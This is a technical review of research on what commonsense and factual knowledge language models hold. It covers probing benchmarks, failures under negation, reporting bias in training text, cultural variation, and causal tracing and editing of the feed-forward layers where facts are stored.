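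Names can also give answers away. Adolphs and colleagues suspect that BERT's score on birthplaces comes from associating Italian-sounding names with Italy, and they note that adding examples to the prompt lowered its Google-RE score from 10.5% to 7.0%. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's ‘Factual’ Predictions* (2022) lists several related criticisms of LAMA, including the hypothesis that models mostly pick whichever word of the right type is most similar to the head. Petroni and colleagues had themselves warned that BERT might be matching heads with tails that often appear near them. "Birds" and "fly" often appear together, so a model can complete "Birds can ..." correctly without having learned what birds can do.

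### Negated and misprimed questions

If a model only associates "birds" with "fly", adding "not" should make little difference to its predictions. Kassner and Schütze (2019) tested this in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* by adding negations to LAMA's sentences. BERT-large completes both "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ..." with "fly", at probabilities of about 61% and 74% respectively. It also completes "A beagle is not a type of ..." with "dog".

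The full results are less extreme than these examples. On 2,996 ConceptNet sentences that were easy to negate, BERT-large gave the same top answer with and without the negation 31% of the time. Kassner and Schütze put more weight on the ranking of the whole vocabulary, which barely changed, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two rankings. Most of the 21,000 words are poor answers either way, which makes a high correlation unsurprising, so they compared it with the effect of changing the head, for example from Einstein to Newton. This usually changed the ranking more than adding "not" did. BERT-large did react to negation, but weakly, and when its top answer changed, the new one wasn't always right.

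Text alone would teach negation badly because people write about birds that cannot fly, such as penguins, but almost nobody writes that birds cannot drive. A model that predicts text well might therefore put "fly" after "Birds cannot". Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences were too rare in the training text, so they trained a small BERT from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. The language had 200 made-up subjects and ten pairs of opposites, such as good and bad. The model reproduced the sentences it had seen with about 90% accuracy, but its accuracy was only about 20% on new sentences that followed logically from those, such as "x is not bad" after "x is good", so balancing the text was not enough. When they then fine-tuned the model to label sentences true or false, it got every new sentence right.

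That last result shows that BERT's design can handle negation, but the fine-tuning might have taught it negation from scratch. We therefore can't tell whether BERT had already learned negation from text and failed to express it. The same ambiguity arises whenever fine-tuning on triples improves a model.

Kassner and Schütze based their other test on priming, the psychological effect in which seeing a word influences a person's next response. They took questions that BERT-large had answered correctly and put a misleading word in front, which people would ignore. Given "Talk? Birds can ...", the model answered "talk" with a probability of about 82%. On the 146 ConceptNet questions in this test, accuracy fell from 100% to 48% when the added word was chosen at random, and to 17% when it was a wrong answer that the model had already ranked high. Placing 20 neutral sentences such as "Good to know."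 between these wrong answers and the questions raised accuracy only to 29%.

These figures are rough because there were only 146 questions, but they suggest that everyday facts are easier to disrupt than encyclopedic ones. A random word lowered BERT-large's score by 52 points on ConceptNet and by 13 to 27 points on the three groups of T-REx relations. In ordinary writing, a word that has just appeared is likely to appear again, and pretraining rewards a model for expecting it. This explains the behaviour, and one can argue that it makes the test unfair to a text predictor. It is a weak defence, though, because someone who knows that ravens fly can still say so after hearing the word "talk".

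These experiments and the scoring problems explain why BERT-large may know more or less than its 19% on LAMA suggests. The model can encode a fact and still score 0 if the answer key lists another word, the prompt is obscurely worded, or the model gives a synonym more probability. It can also score 1 by association alone, in which case a single stray word can change its answer.

### Probes of current models

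Several of these problems came from the test format and have mostly disappeared with it. Today's models write full sentences, so testers no longer need one-word tails or a ranked vocabulary, and a person or another model can accept "bathtub" for "whirlpool bath". Answers still change with the wording of the prompt and with the surrounding text, as in the car-wash tests.

The newer methods mostly try to distinguish facts that a model lacks from facts that it fails to recall. Calderon and colleagues found that recall failures account for a larger share of errors in larger, stronger models, and for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. They also found that letting frontier models reason before answering cut recall failures from roughly a third or a quarter of the facts to 11–12%. If a model can find a fact by reasoning, a wrong answer given without reasoning is poor evidence that the model lacks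 it.

*Inside-Out* (2025) gives a more extreme case. It compares how a model scores candidate answers with what it writes when asked the same question 1,000 times. On average, for 7.2% of the questions, the model scored a correct answer above every incorrect candidate but never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts, so a tester who read only the output would conclude that the model didn't know it.

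*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) offers a simpler check that uses only a model's output. The tester supplies the first token of the correct answer and lets the model write the rest. If the model completes the answer, the fact was probably there and needed only a cue. Because the first token may narrow the options enough for the model to guess, the method also supplies, as a control, incorrect first tokens from answers of the same type that are equally probable beforehand. The check suits names of several tokens. It would be hard to apply to common sense, where the whole answer is often one token, such as "fly" or "energy", so the cue would be the answer itself.

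All of these methods have to question the model about every fact. Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, try to predict which facts a model will get right without asking about each one. They first ask the model whether each of a sample of facts is true, and record which it gets right. They then turn each fact into a vector with a separate text-embedding model (a program that places similar sentences close together) and train a simple classifier to predict from the vector whether the language model will be right. For GPT-4o, the best classifier was correct on 89% of new facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. Always predicting the more common outcome would be correct on 69%. On another database, YAGO, the classifier reached only 60%, against 51% for the same baseline. The method may be useful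 for finding gaps in a large collection of triples. But it predicts how the model will do on a yes-or-no question, so it has the same weaknesses as that question, including lucky guesses.

All four lines of work use encyclopedic facts, so we still don't know how much everyday knowledge current models hold but fail to recall.

Negation is the clearest example of an old failure that persists. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any other city would be a correct answer to the second. Among pairs where the model answered the first question correctly, they measured how often it gave the same answer to the second. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52% of these pairs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. The six open-weight models (those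 whose parameters anyone can download) ranged from 37% for Gemma 3 27B to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B.

These percentages don't mean that current models are worse at negation than BERT-large with its 31%. Kassner and Schütze counted all questions, including those the model had got wrong, while Yoon and colleagues kept only those it had answered correctly. Models are more confident about those, and Yoon and colleagues found that confidence makes repetition more likely. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is also an odd question, so a model may sometimes treat "not" as a mistake and answer the usual question. That is unlikely to explain half the cases, and the link with confidence is troubling either way, because being sure that Madrid is the capital should make it easier to avoid saying Madrid.

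The questions in that study concern encyclopedic facts, invented worlds and pictures. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to common sense, with sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a ...", which one model completed with "bird". The researchers tested six open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on 648 pairs of positive and negated sentences. For each sentence, they checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the right answer for the positive version or the right answer for the negated one. The models chose correctly for 92–97% of the positive sentences and 45–58% of the negated ones, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

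Zhou and colleagues then used a more lenient test, checking whether adding "not" moved the probabilities in the right direction, even if the wrong word stayed ahead. It did in 95–98% of the pairs. So "not" does affect the models' predictions, but usually too weakly to overturn the familiar association. A model can therefore pass a test of whether "not" changes the probabilities and fail a test of whether the final answer is right. This helps explain the disagreement that followed Kassner and Schütze's paper, when later researchers found some BERT-like models to be sensitive to negation if the sentence gave enough context.

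When Zhou and colleagues switched off attention in the later layers, which they had identified as the source of the familiar association, Llama 3.1's accuracy on negated sentences rose from 51% to 68%. This required no new training, so the model already had at least some of the ability. Yoon and colleagues instead fine-tuned models to shift their preference away from the original answer, with a larger shift when the model had been more confident in it. The models then repeated the original answer less often, and their other abilities were damaged less than by ordinary fine-tuning.

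## Which everyday facts does text teach badly?

Writers leave out obvious facts, both positive ones and negative ones, such as that birds cannot drive. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, but "breathed" only 725,000. People wrote "was late" about fifteen times as often as "was on time", and "won the race" six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. This reporting bias led Sap and colleagues to pay people to write ATOMIC.

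Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why text misrepresents how common things are. Writers try to give readers as much information as they need and no more, so they call a yellow pencil "a pencil" but a blue one "a blue pencil". They also choose subjects that interest people. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often per mile as aeroplanes, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. No simple correction fixes this, because unusual things don't always get more attention. For example, a scratch on the arm is unusual, but hardly anyone reports it. "Brown hair" also still appears more often than "red hair", with 595,000 mentions to 383,000, though red hair is much rarer than those counts suggest.

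A model that predicts text has a direct incentive to reproduce the bias. Suppose that colour $c$ fills the blank in "a ... banana" in a share $f(c)$ of the training text, and that the model gives it probability $p(c)$. The average training loss on that blank is

$$-\sum_c f(c)\log p(c),$$

which is lowest when $p(c) = f(c)$ for every colour. According to Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, "green banana" is 4.3 times as frequent as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. A perfect predictor of those books, choosing between the two colours, would therefore give green about 81%. It would be right about the books and wrong about bananas.

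But "Most bananas are ..." is a different context, and training doesn't force a model to give the same answer there. Text also contains indirect evidence. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. So a model could in principle learn the truth from biased text, if it does more than link "banana" with the colour that most often appears next to it.

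Text contains plenty of evidence about bananas, but taken together it is misleading. Other facts, such as the number of legs on an ant, may appear too rarely for a model to learn them. Still others are true in one country and false in another. More text of the same kind could help with the ant, but it would repeat the error about bananas and would not show which country a question is about.

### Facts that text misstates in aggregate

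Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons using BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT trained on more text. They used US statistics to estimate how often people do or undergo various things in a lifetime, from breathing to being murdered. They compared these frequencies with counts from web text and with the scores the models gave each verb in sentences such as "The person is ...". They measured the mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of proportions are identical. It was 2.94 for the raw counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2, so the models were further from reality than the text was. The models' scores were more accurate than the counts for some common actions, such as eating and blinking, but exaggerated dying even more. BERT's training on Wikipedia,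 which has many biographies of dead people, may be part of the reason.

This test is a little unfair, because "The person is ..." isn't a question about frequency, and "killed" is a sensible completion whatever one believes about murder rates. The result shows that the bias carries over into the models' predictions, but it is weaker evidence of how they would answer if asked whether people breathe more often than they murder.

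Shwartz and Choi tested knowledge of event outcomes by having models continue sentences such as "The man turned on the faucet. As a result, ...". The largest GPT-2 model wrote in one run that water gushed out of the sink, and in another that the man's blood was sprayed everywhere. They also tested models on two-choice questions about causes and effects. The largest GPT-2 scored highest, at 61%, compared with 58% for the smallest and 55% for a baseline that does not use the question. Adding sentences like "but it didn't break", which Gordon and Van Durme had recommended as a source of typical outcomes, usually lowered accuracy because the models gave too little weight to the negation.

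Colour gives a cleaner test, because people can say what colour things usually are. Paik and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colours. They then sorted the objects into 198 with one typical colour, such as carrots, 208 with a few, such as apples, and 115 that can be almost any colour, such as cars. In the digitised books, a colour word preceded the one-colour objects 5.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% for the any-colour objects. This fits the idea that writers leave out a colour the reader can assume.

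The models Paik and colleagues tested were no better at identifying objects' colours than simple counts from books. For one-colour objects, the most frequent colour in the books was the right one 43.9% of the time. RoBERTa scored 42.9% and GPT-2 XL 40.4%, even though the researchers tried several wordings and kept the best result for each object. The models' colour rankings also agreed more closely with the book counts than with the human ratings. The researchers concluded that training on text alone is inherently limited.

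In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested much larger models on the same objects, always with the same wording, as in "It is known that most bananas have the color ...". The table shows how often each model ranked the right colour first for the one-colour objects. The GPT-3 sizes are outside estimates.

| Model | Parameters | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
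|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, smallest | 350 million | 20.2% | 19.7% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 30.8% | 32.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 39.9% | 53.5% |
| GPT-3, largest | 175 billion | 71.2% | 82.3% |
| Google's PaLM | 8 billion | 34.8% | 53.0% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 44.4% | 73.2% |
| PaLM, largest | 540 billion | 53.0% | 80.8% |

The largest models' scores may be close to the highest achievable. Liu and colleagues examined ten errors made by the largest PaLM model and found only one clear mistake, involving a red picnic basket. The other nine involved ambiguous questions or quirks of the data.

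A closer fit to the counts does not fully explain the larger models' improvement. Across all 521 objects, with five examples in the prompt, the correlation between GPT-3's rankings and the human ratings rose from 0.25 for the smallest model to 0.62 for the largest. Its correlation with the book counts rose from 0.42 to 0.57 and then slipped to 0.56. Liu and colleagues mention that large models may simply have memorised sentences that state an object's usual colour. The training text may contain such sentences even where the counts miss them, because the counts include only colours written directly before an object. If so, the right answer was in the text, and the smaller models failed to pick it out from the more numerous misleading mentions. Either way, Paik and colleagues' conclusion was too strong, at least for colour. GPT-3 and PaLM date from 2020 and 2022, so today's leading models probably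 have little difficulty with typical colours.

Images help too, without requiring such large models. Paik and colleagues tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP can't fill in blanks, so they left each model's parameters unchanged and trained a small classifier to read colours from its internal vectors. They used up to 311 objects for training and others for testing. The average correlation with the human ratings was 0.64 for CLIP, 0.55 for RoBERTa and 0.54 for GPT-2. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research in which blind people's beliefs about animal colours fit the inadequate colour information in sighted people's language. So the difficulty seems to lie partly in language itself, not only in how these models learn from it.

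### Facts that text rarely states

People rarely write that a man has two legs, and they seem even less likely to mention how many legs a bird has. In *Birds have four legs?!*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2020) built NumerSense, a test of such facts. They took sentences from Open Mind Common Sense that contain a word for a small number, corrected them by hand, and hid the number, as in "A bird usually has ... legs". This gave 1,131 questions on topics including animals, objects, shapes and units. A model answers correctly if it ranks the right number word above the eleven others.

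Larger models did better, but all scored far below the 89.7% that people reached when they weren't allowed to look anything up. The smaller and larger versions of BERT scored 32.0% and 37.6%, and those of RoBERTa scored 36.0% and 45.9%. Fine-tuning on about 10,500 other general statements containing numbers raised the larger RoBERTa to 54.1%. As with negation, the gain doesn't show whether fine-tuning added knowledge or helped the model use knowledge it already had.

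The title comes from BERT-large's answer to the question about birds. When Lin and colleagues replaced "bird" with 1,000 random words, BERT-large still gave "four" an average probability of 39%, compared with 18% for "two". It had apparently learned to associate "legs" with "four", mostly regardless of whose legs they were. Small edits could also change its correct answers. In one example, inserting the word "round" changed its answer from "four", which was correct, to "two". When the researchers added many such variants to the test, the larger RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 45.9% to 35.7%.

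Models usually learn from pictures paired with captions, and people leave things out of captions too, so a model can miss facts that a picture shows clearly, such as how many legs a standing bird has. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people writing "at the game today!" rather than "37 people standing behind a field". Kamath and colleagues searched two billion web captions for words that express number, position, negation and time, and checked samples by hand to estimate how many uses were genuine. They also tested whether models could choose the right description of a picture. The CLIP models in the table learned from captions of this kind, and the commercial models date from 2024.

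| What the description depends on | Estimated share of captions | Random guessing | CLIP models | Best commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number ("3 light bulbs") | 1.7% | 11% | 43–64% | 92.3% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Position ("left of", "under") | 0.1% | 25% | 26–31% | 98.5% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) |
| Negation ("not") | 0.1% | 25% | 12–13% | 64.7% (OpenAI's o1) |
| Time ("before", "after") | 0.2% | 50% | 52–59% | 97.0% (o1) |

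The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of the captions, which helps to explain why colour is easier. A colour also looks similar across objects, such as black shoes and a black horse, while a scene described as "before a game" looks nothing like one described as "before an exam". On negation, the CLIP models did worse than chance because they tended to ignore "not" and pick a description of something in the picture.

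Kamath and colleagues compared 32 CLIP models that differed in size and amount of training. Increasing either didn't help with position or time, barely helped with negation, and improved counting so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take orders of magnitude more computing. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help either, which suggests that the omissions aren't unique to English speakers. The paper's title makes a broader claim, but the commercial models came close to perfect on position and time. Their makers don't publish the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether scale or deliberately collected examples made the difference.

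Asking people to include the missing information works better than relying on them to mention it unprompted. Kamath and colleagues had crowdworkers caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under the instructions from an existing captioning project, 2 captions contained a negation and 2 mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, 52 captions contained a negation and 44 mentioned what came before or after. Requests for counts and positions did not produce sentences about time. The researchers then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open model that takes images and text, on about 26,000 examples. Its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4% when 39% of the examples involved counting, but only to 50.7% with the same number of ordinary examples.

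That gain is modest, but ATOMIC was built with the same method. Having a model write the data instead does not necessarily avoid the problem. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA's original training data, which still contained little negation and few references to time. GPT-4 mentioned number and position more often, as instructed, but many of those statements were wrong.

### Facts that hold only in some places

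Some everyday facts vary by country, so neither images nor larger models can supply one answer that is right everywhere. The driver's seat is on the left in China and on the right in Kenya, and wedding dresses are typically white in the United States and red in India. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on such questions about five countries, with 125 items per country and about four options per question. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy without examples in the prompt.

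| Country in the question | Asked in English | Asked in a local language |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 81% | (English) |
| China | 85% | 89% (Chinese) |
| India | 81% | 70% (Hindi) |
| Kenya | 53% | 45% (Swahili) |
| Iran | 44% | 51% (Farsi) |

The gap is specific to local knowledge. When Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether general statements such as "Water freezes into ice when cooled" are true in a given country, it answered yes 87–88% of the time for all five countries. It isn't clear that a larger model would close the gap. Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, did better than GPT-4 on Iran and Kenya, though there were so few questions that the difference could be due to chance.

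Models do badly on some everyday facts partly because they fail to state what they have encoded. GPT-3.5 answered 79% of the questions about India correctly in English but 59% in Hindi, so it must have encoded some facts that it did not state when asked in Hindi. Models also associate universal facts with some countries more than others. Shen and colleagues asked them to name the one country where a universal statement, such as "Accidents can happen to anyone", was most likely to be true. Across all the models, they named the United States 6.8 times as often as Kenya.

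Newer tests show higher averages and the same unevenness. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries created *Global PIQA* (2025), which has since been updated with 2026 models. Its two parts help separate skill in a language from knowledge of the place where people speak it. The first has 103 questions about physical objects, space, time and counting, chosen to avoid local customs and translated into 131 language varieties. For the second, native speakers wrote 100 questions for each of 136 varieties, and about 60% of these involve local food, customs or other culture-specific things. Some of the leading commercial models average over 90% on both parts.

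In Lingala, a language of central Africa, the best model answered 92% of the translated questions correctly but only 72% of the local ones. The real gap is wider, because the local questions have two options instead of four, which makes guessing more successful. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, those scores correspond to knowing about 89% and 44% of the answers. For Plateau Malagasy, from Madagascar, the same calculation gives 93% and 52%. In Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, the best model scored only 33% on the translated questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so there the language itself is the main obstacle. The local questions vary in difficulty, so small differences between languages mean little.

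Multiple-choice questions also make models look better than they are at stating local facts. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) report in *SemEval-2026 Task 7* on a competition with questions such as what schoolchildren in a country usually eat as a snack. At least five native speakers supplied the answers for each of the 33 combinations of language and place. On the newly collected questions, GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7% when choosing from four options and 59.5% when writing a short answer. For Morocco, with both formats in English, it scored 84.9% and 43.4%.

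Some of that difference comes from strict marking. Written answers had to match a listed answer exactly, apart from adjustments for accents, word endings and the like. When one team had people check its Persian answers, the score rose by 18 percentage points. Exact matching also makes it harder to compare languages, but GPT-4.1 did better on questions about France in French (79%) than in English (67%), and better on questions about Ireland in English (60%) than in Irish (41%). Asking in the local language may help a model recall local facts if the model handles that language well.

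A country may still be too large a unit. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked five people from each of five regions of India 611 questions about everyday life. They accepted an answer for a region if at least four of its five people agreed. All five regions had an accepted answer to 132 questions, and those answers matched across the country for only 52. When asked about games at harvest festivals, for instance, southerners named the bull-taming sport jallikattu, while people from central India named kite flying. Five people are a small sample of a region, and the matching was strict, with "silk" and "silk and cotton" counting as different answers, but many of these questions clearly have no single Indian answer.

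Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave fully correct answers to 13–21% of the questions about a named region of India and completely wrong answers to 11–18%. Most answers were partly right, which can mean the model left out a detail or added practices from elsewhere. When the question didn't name a region, the models chose answers from central and northern India 30–40% more often than if they had chosen evenly among regions.

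Triples have the same weakness, because they have no separate slot for the place where the fact holds. The triple (driver's seat, AtLocation, left side) is true in China and false in Kenya, so fine-tuning on it would make a model better for some users and worse for others. The triple has to include the place, and someone who lives there has to supply the answer. A model can instead look facts up when it gets a question, but the results so far are mixed. One team in the competition that Ousidhoum and colleagues describe found that giving a model retrieved documents improved its answers about Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes worsened those about Britain and the United States. The top-ranked team on short answers combined retrieval with GPT-5.2, and its average of 59.5% only matched GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt.

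## Where in the network is commonsense knowledge held?

The tests so far measure only a model's answers, so they don't show what its parameters encode. Other researchers look for the parts of the network that produce an answer. If each everyday fact were stored in a few identifiable places, they could check for it without depending on the wording of a question, and could correct a wrong one without retraining the whole model. Most of this work concerns encyclopedic facts, and the few studies of commonsense have conflicting findings on whether such places exist.

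### Feed-forward layers as memories

Feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, so they are a natural place to look. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each of these layers works as a collection of small memories, each with a key and a value. They write the layer as

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

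Here $x$ is the vector at one position in the text, the keys $k_i$ are the rows of $K$, the values $v_i$ are the rows of $V$, and $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero. This is $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h)$ from the earlier block formula in different notation. The better $x$ matches $k_i$, the more of $v_i$ the layer adds to the vector. Suppose that after "Lemons taste" the product $x \cdot k_1$ is 2 and $x \cdot k_2$ is −1. The layer then adds $2v_1$ and none of $v_2$. If $v_1$ raises the score of the word "sour", the model becomes more likely to write it.

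Any feed-forward layer fits this formula, even in an untrained network, so the proposal is interesting only if training gives the keys and values recognisable meanings. Geva and colleagues checked this in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, with 4,096 memories per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. For example, a key in layer 1 responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and a key in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows.

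To interpret the values, the researchers converted each one into a ranking of the vocabulary. They then checked whether the top word was the one that came next in the passage that best activated its key. The two words almost never matched in the first ten layers, but they matched for up to 3.5% of the memories in later layers. That rate is low, though random guessing would give only 0.0004%.

These results don't suggest that each memory holds one fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's memories, and for at least 68% of inputs the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual memory. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the key-value description, and compares these memories with the units from sparse autoencoders, a newer tool for splitting a model's internal states into interpretable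 parts.

### Causal tracing

A key can respond to a topic without affecting the model's answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which tests for such an effect by running the model three times on the same sentence.

In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers record every internal state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell which landmark the sentence is about. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one recorded state, such as the vector at the last token of the name after block 15, and let the model compute the rest. If $P$ is the probability of "Seattle", then

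$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.90 (clean), 0.10 (with noise) and 0.50 (with one state restored). The total effect is 0.80 and the indirect effect is 0.40, so restoring this state recovers half of what the noise removed. If restoring a different state gives only 0.12, its indirect effect is 0.02 and that state matters much less. Repeating the restored run for every position and layer maps where the relevant information passes.

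Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring only the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the outputs of feed-forward layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention layers. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve what the model has learned about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

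They tested this by rewriting a fact. Their method, ROME, treats the second matrix $W$ of one feed-forward layer as a memory that turns a key $k$ into a value $Wk$. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes the layer's activity on the last token of "Space Needle" as the key $k_*$, searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix to

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

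Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and multiplying by its inverse keeps changes to other memories small. On 10,000 test facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. A later method, MEMIT, makes thousands of such changes at once and spreads them over several layers.

### Tracing and editing everyday judgements

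Gupta and colleagues applied both steps to commonsense. They used two collections of short statements that people had labelled plausible or implausible. PEP3k has 3,062 statements about physical events, such as "Soil absorbs oil", and 20Q has 5,096 statements from games of Twenty Questions, such as "Sunglasses block sun". Because a commonsense judgement can depend on any word in the sentence, they corrupted the subject, the verb and the object in turn.

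Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL correctly labelled 51.3% of the PEP3k statements and 51.9% of those from 20Q, which is close to chance, and the tracing maps showed no localized pattern. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 1,225 labelled PEP3k statements. Its accuracy on other PEP3k statements rose to 77.1%, and a similar procedure on 20Q gave 74.0%. After fine-tuning, the maps showed clear effects at the corrupted word in early feed-forward layers. On PEP3k, these effects were strongest in layer 5 for subjects and verbs and in layer 12 for objects, compared with layer 15 in Meng and colleagues' maps of encyclopedic facts.

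Gupta and colleagues next tried to repair the fine-tuned model's mistakes with either a version of MEMIT or more fine-tuning. They used 306 statements to choose the settings for each method, then applied the methods to 1,531 others, about 24% of which the model had got wrong. The table gives the results for PEP3k. F1 covers all 1,531 statements, including those the model had already labelled correctly, and an epoch is one pass through the training examples.

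| Repair method | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 76.5 |
| Direct edit at the verb, layers 6–8 | 88.3% | 7.0% | 91.9 |
| Fine-tuning, stopped at the best point | 50.8% | 9.8% | 80.9 |
| Fine-tuning, fixed number of epochs | 98.9% | 55.3% | 56.9 |

Fine-tuning for a fixed number of epochs corrected nearly every mistake but made the model less accurate overall. The model had been right about three statements in four, and fine-tuning made it get 55% of those wrong, so it lost far more right answers than it gained. It was trained on its mistakes, and a model can fit those by reversing its judgements in general. Adding statements that the model already labelled correctly to the training data would probably have made fine-tuning more competitive.

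Both methods received the right label for every mistake they repaired, so the score of 91.9 measures how well they inserted known answers without damaging other answers, not whether the edited model judges new statements better.

A second test used 265 statements that both sizes of GPT-2 had got wrong. For each one, the researchers had GPT-3 write paraphrases, related statements whose labels the edit should not affect, and short reasoning steps that support the right label. After the verb edit, the model labelled 37% of the paraphrases correctly, up from 34%, and its accuracy on the reasoning steps stayed at 31%. It also changed its answer on more than 40% of the related statements. After the subject edit, it labelled 48% of the paraphrases correctly. Some of the test items are poor. For example, "Furnishings make noise" is marked as false in the answer key, so "Furniture can be noisy" is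 too, which most people would dispute. Even so, the edits mostly corrected particular sentences and much less often the idea behind them.

### Did fine-tuning reveal the pattern or create it?

The missing pattern in the untuned model is weak evidence that the model lacked the knowledge. Tracing measures how much of the right answer's probability returns when a hidden state is restored. If the model is only guessing between true and false, noise that hides a word barely lowers that probability. When it falls from 0.52 to 0.50, for example, restoring a state can recover very little. GPT-2 had also never learned to label statements. Gupta and colleagues tried Holtzman and colleagues' correction for competing wordings, but accuracy on PEP3k rose only to 52.9%.

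The 1,225 short statements seem too few to teach a model most of what it needs to judge the others, so the fine-tuned model probably drew on associations it had learned in pretraining. This doesn't tell us where the untuned model held that knowledge, because fine-tuning may have created the pathway from "soil" and "absorbs" to the label "True".

Changing a model's parameters can produce such a pattern, since the edit at the verb strengthened a weaker effect there. When Gupta and colleagues traced the statements they had corrected, the average indirect effect at the verb was 0.468 in the edited model and 0.200 in the fine-tuned one. A fairer test would trace everyday sentences that the untuned model already completes correctly, as Meng and colleagues did with encyclopedic ones.

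The method may also partly explain why the effects appear so early. A name like "Space Needle" has several tokens, so restoring an early state at its last token removes only part of the noise. The corrupted word in "Soil absorbs oil" is much shorter, and if it is a single token, restoring its state near the bottom of the network removes nearly all the noise, regardless of what the model knows about soil. The evidence for the role of the feed-forward layers is stronger, because the effect of those early states dropped clearly when the researchers held the feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values.

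### Evidence that storage is dispersed

*Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) reports a wider spread without using fine-tuning or true-or-false labels. The researchers turned ATOMIC triples into 15,600 prompts with free-text answers. In one example, PersonX is about to get married, and the listed answer for what PersonX wants as a result is "live happily ever after". They corrupted the part of the prompt before the relation and restored internal states as before. Most answers have many tokens, so they replaced the answer's probability with GPT-4 and Llama 3 ratings of how closely the model's text matched the answer.

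For each of 2,300 prompts, they recorded the three layers that helped most. Among feed-forward layers, these were mainly in the early and middle parts of the network, which roughly fits Gupta and colleagues' result. Among attention layers, they were scattered through most of it. The researchers concluded that commonsense knowledge, unlike encyclopedic facts, is spread across both kinds of layer.

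However, the two kinds of knowledge in this comparison also differ in answer length. The listed answers average 16 tokens, while the paper's example of an encyclopedic fact needs only "Apple". A long answer draws on grammar and several pieces of knowledge, so it would probably involve more of the network even if it covered an encyclopedic subject, such as the history of a record company. Unedited GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, also scored only 14.5 out of 100 for giving the listed answers. If the traced model was no better, many clean runs contained little of the answer to restore.

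The researchers ran a follow-up experiment to confirm the locations, but its similarity measure is hard to interpret. They compared the vector entering each layer with the vector leaving it, and also compared the 50 most likely next words predicted from each vector. They first state that a similarity near zero marks the layers with the greatest influence on recall, but in the results they write that it means the layer is "not very helpful" for the final prediction.

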